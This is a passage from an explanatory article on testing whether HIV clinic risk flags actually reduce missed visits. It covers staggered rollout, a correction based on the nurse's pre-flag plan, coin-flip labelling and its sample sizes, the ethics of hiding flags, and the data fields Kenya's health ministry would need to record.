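Choosing whole clinics has another advantage. If a clinic shows flags for only some patients, a nurse who sees them every day may learn to recognise the kind of patient the model flags, and phone similar patients whose flags are hidden. This would make the flags look less useful than they are.

### Introducing flags clinic by clinic

A programme that plans to give every clinic flags can randomise the order in which clinics start using them, as the AMPATH trial does. Chislett and colleagues mention a trial of this kind in Wales, of a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Clinics still waiting for flags serve as the comparison group, and their records, which flags have not yet affected, can be used to retrain the model.

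However, the comparison ends when the last clinic starts, and retraining may go on for years after that. A programme could also stagger each major update, but this would show only whether the new model works better than the old one.

### Asking the nurse before showing the flag

Boeken and colleagues offer a correction that hides no flags for good. It would work like this in an HIV clinic:

1. Before the flag appears, the software asks the nurse what he plans to do for the patient, and records the answer.
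2. The nurse sees the flag and acts. The clinic records what he did and whether the patient came.
3. An analyst uses these records to predict missed visits from the patient's features and the nurse's actual response.
4. The analyst then uses that model to predict what would have happened if the nurse had followed his original plan.
5. A second model learns to reproduce those predictions from the patient's features alone. This is the baseline prediction.

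Suppose the nurse originally planned to phone ten of the 100 high-risk patients. After seeing the flags, he phones 90, of whom 18 miss their visits, and four of the ten he doesn't phone miss theirs. Ordinary retraining would predict a 22% risk and drop the flag. The correction estimates the risk under his original plan, using the 20% rate among patients he phoned for the ten he planned to phone, and the 40% rate among those he didn't for the other 90. This gives 38%, so the flag stays. The difference between 38% and 22% means the flags prevented an estimated 16 missed visits.

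Boeken and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. Introducing the system lowered the average rate of bad outcomes by 0.47, ordinary retraining would have raised it by 0.47 again, and their method detected this before anyone used the retrained model. (The formula they print implies a smaller swing, of about 0.28, but the same pattern.)

The method needs some flagged patients whom the nurse doesn't phone. If he phones all 100, the records can't show what happens to flagged patients without a call. The patients he doesn't phone must also resemble those he does, except in ways the clinic records. And the recorded response has to capture everything the flag changes. If the flag also makes him colder on the phone, a record that he phoned misses part of its effect.

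His stated plan may also become less reliable. After a year of seeing flags, he may guess which patients will be flagged and plan accordingly. Because he has to answer an extra question for every patient, he may start clicking whatever answer is quickest.

### Assigning flags by coin flip

*Actions Have Consequences*, by Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), proposes testing whether predictions affect outcomes before anyone builds a model. Researchers assign "high risk" or "low risk" to people at random, wait, and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Because chance decided who got which label, a clear difference means that the label or the response to it had an effect. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

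N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] ÷ [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Here α₀ and α₁ are the shares of patients with the bad outcome under each label, and χ² is 3.84 for the usual 5% significance level. For the clinic's high-risk patients, with shares of 40% and 20%, N is about 41. A study of that size would have only about an even chance of finding the effect. It would need about 82 patients in each group for an 80% chance.

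Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. In the Positive Pathways trial, the best estimate was 14 extra visits per 1,000 flags. Even if the flags were independent of one another, detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability would take nearly 15,000 flags in each group, far more than the trial had. Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the available sample "regions of indistinguishability". In data from a fashion website, they detected a tiny effect only about half the time with samples of 100,000.

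The test also assumes that the effect is similar for everyone, so it can miss benefits to some patients and harms to others that cancel out. Late outcomes and recording errors, both common in HIV records, are also a problem.

Random labels are also harder to justify than hidden flags, since staff would see "high risk" beside patients who always come to their appointments. A clinic could avoid most of this problem by assigning labels at random only among patients whom a model already rates as high risk, which is the same as hiding some flags at random.

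### Whether it is fair to hide a flag

Doctors usually consider a randomised trial ethical if experts don't know which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Chislett and colleagues argue that hold-out sets generally fail this condition, because a clinic should use a model only if it helps patients, and withholding it from some of them denies them that benefit. They accept that equipoise may exist when a model is first introduced, before anyone has established that it works.

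HIV risk flags are still at that stage, so a patient whose flag is hidden may miss a useful call or avoid a scolding. She can still get the same services, and the nurse can still use his own judgement.

The possible harm from hiding a flag also matters. Chislett and colleagues contrast a model that estimates the risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the next year with one that warns hospital staff every 15 minutes about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Family doctors consider the Scottish estimate alongside much else, so hiding it would probably do little immediate harm. Hiding the sepsis warnings, they write, would be a gross violation of research ethics. For most patients, a retention flag is closer to the Scottish model. A programme could still show staff the flags of people with badly weakened immune systems, for whom an interruption in treatment is dangerous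 much sooner.

Consent is a harder problem because asking each patient would skew the sample, but Chislett and colleagues warn that hiding scores without consent could damage trust in the health system. That matters a great deal in HIV care, where distrust keeps people away. Clinics could put up a notice about the study, let patients opt out, and ask patient groups to help design it. Letting patients opt out would also skew the sample, though probably less than asking each one for consent.

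Ansari and colleagues object that permanently withholding flags at random once a model is in routine use may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce their care. This objection is weaker where staff can't act on every flag anyway, as in the western Kenya pilot, because choosing whom to phone by lottery would not reduce the number of calls.

### What Kenya would need to record

In Nyagah's presentation, Kenya's health ministry plans to keep retraining its model using "intervention outcomes". It also wants the model to recommend which intervention works best, as well as identify who is at risk.

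If the ministry retrains the model only on who came back, it risks the cycles described above, and they would be harder to notice. Kenya's high-risk band contains exactly a quarter of appointments. If its size is fixed, the retrained model would move flags from patients whom the care had helped to other patients, and the total would stay the same.

To avoid this, the records would need at least these fields for each appointment:

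| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Score, risk band, model version and date of calculation | Shows which prediction staff had, and how old it was |
| Whether and when staff opened the score or list | A flag that nobody saw can't have changed care |
| Whether chance decided to hide the flag, and with what probability | Identifies the clean comparison group |
| What the nurse planned before seeing the flag | Needed for the correction by Boeken and colleagues |
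| Every call, text or visit, with date, caller and result | Separates patients reached from those only tried |
| Each service offered, accepted and delivered | "High-risk package" could mean three education sessions or none |
| Why staff did not contact someone | A missing phone number may itself predict an interruption |
| Known obstacles, such as distance or a job elsewhere | Helps compare patients who got different care |
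| Next visit or pick-up, days late, transfer, death and viral load | Distinguishes leaving treatment from changing clinics or dying |

Clinics would have to record the same information for medium- and low-risk patients, who also get calls and may get less attention because others are flagged. Nyagah doesn't say which of these fields Kenya's software already has. To recommend the best intervention, the ministry would also have to assign different services at random to similar patients.

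The hold-out set could be small. Suppose flags cut interruptions in the high-risk band from 10% to the recorded 8.03%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study would need about 3,300 appointments in each group, or 1.2% of the high-risk appointments in a single quarter. It might need somewhat more because patients at the same clinic resemble one another. Hiding those flags would cause about 65 extra interruptions if the flags help that much, but would prevent some if they do harm.
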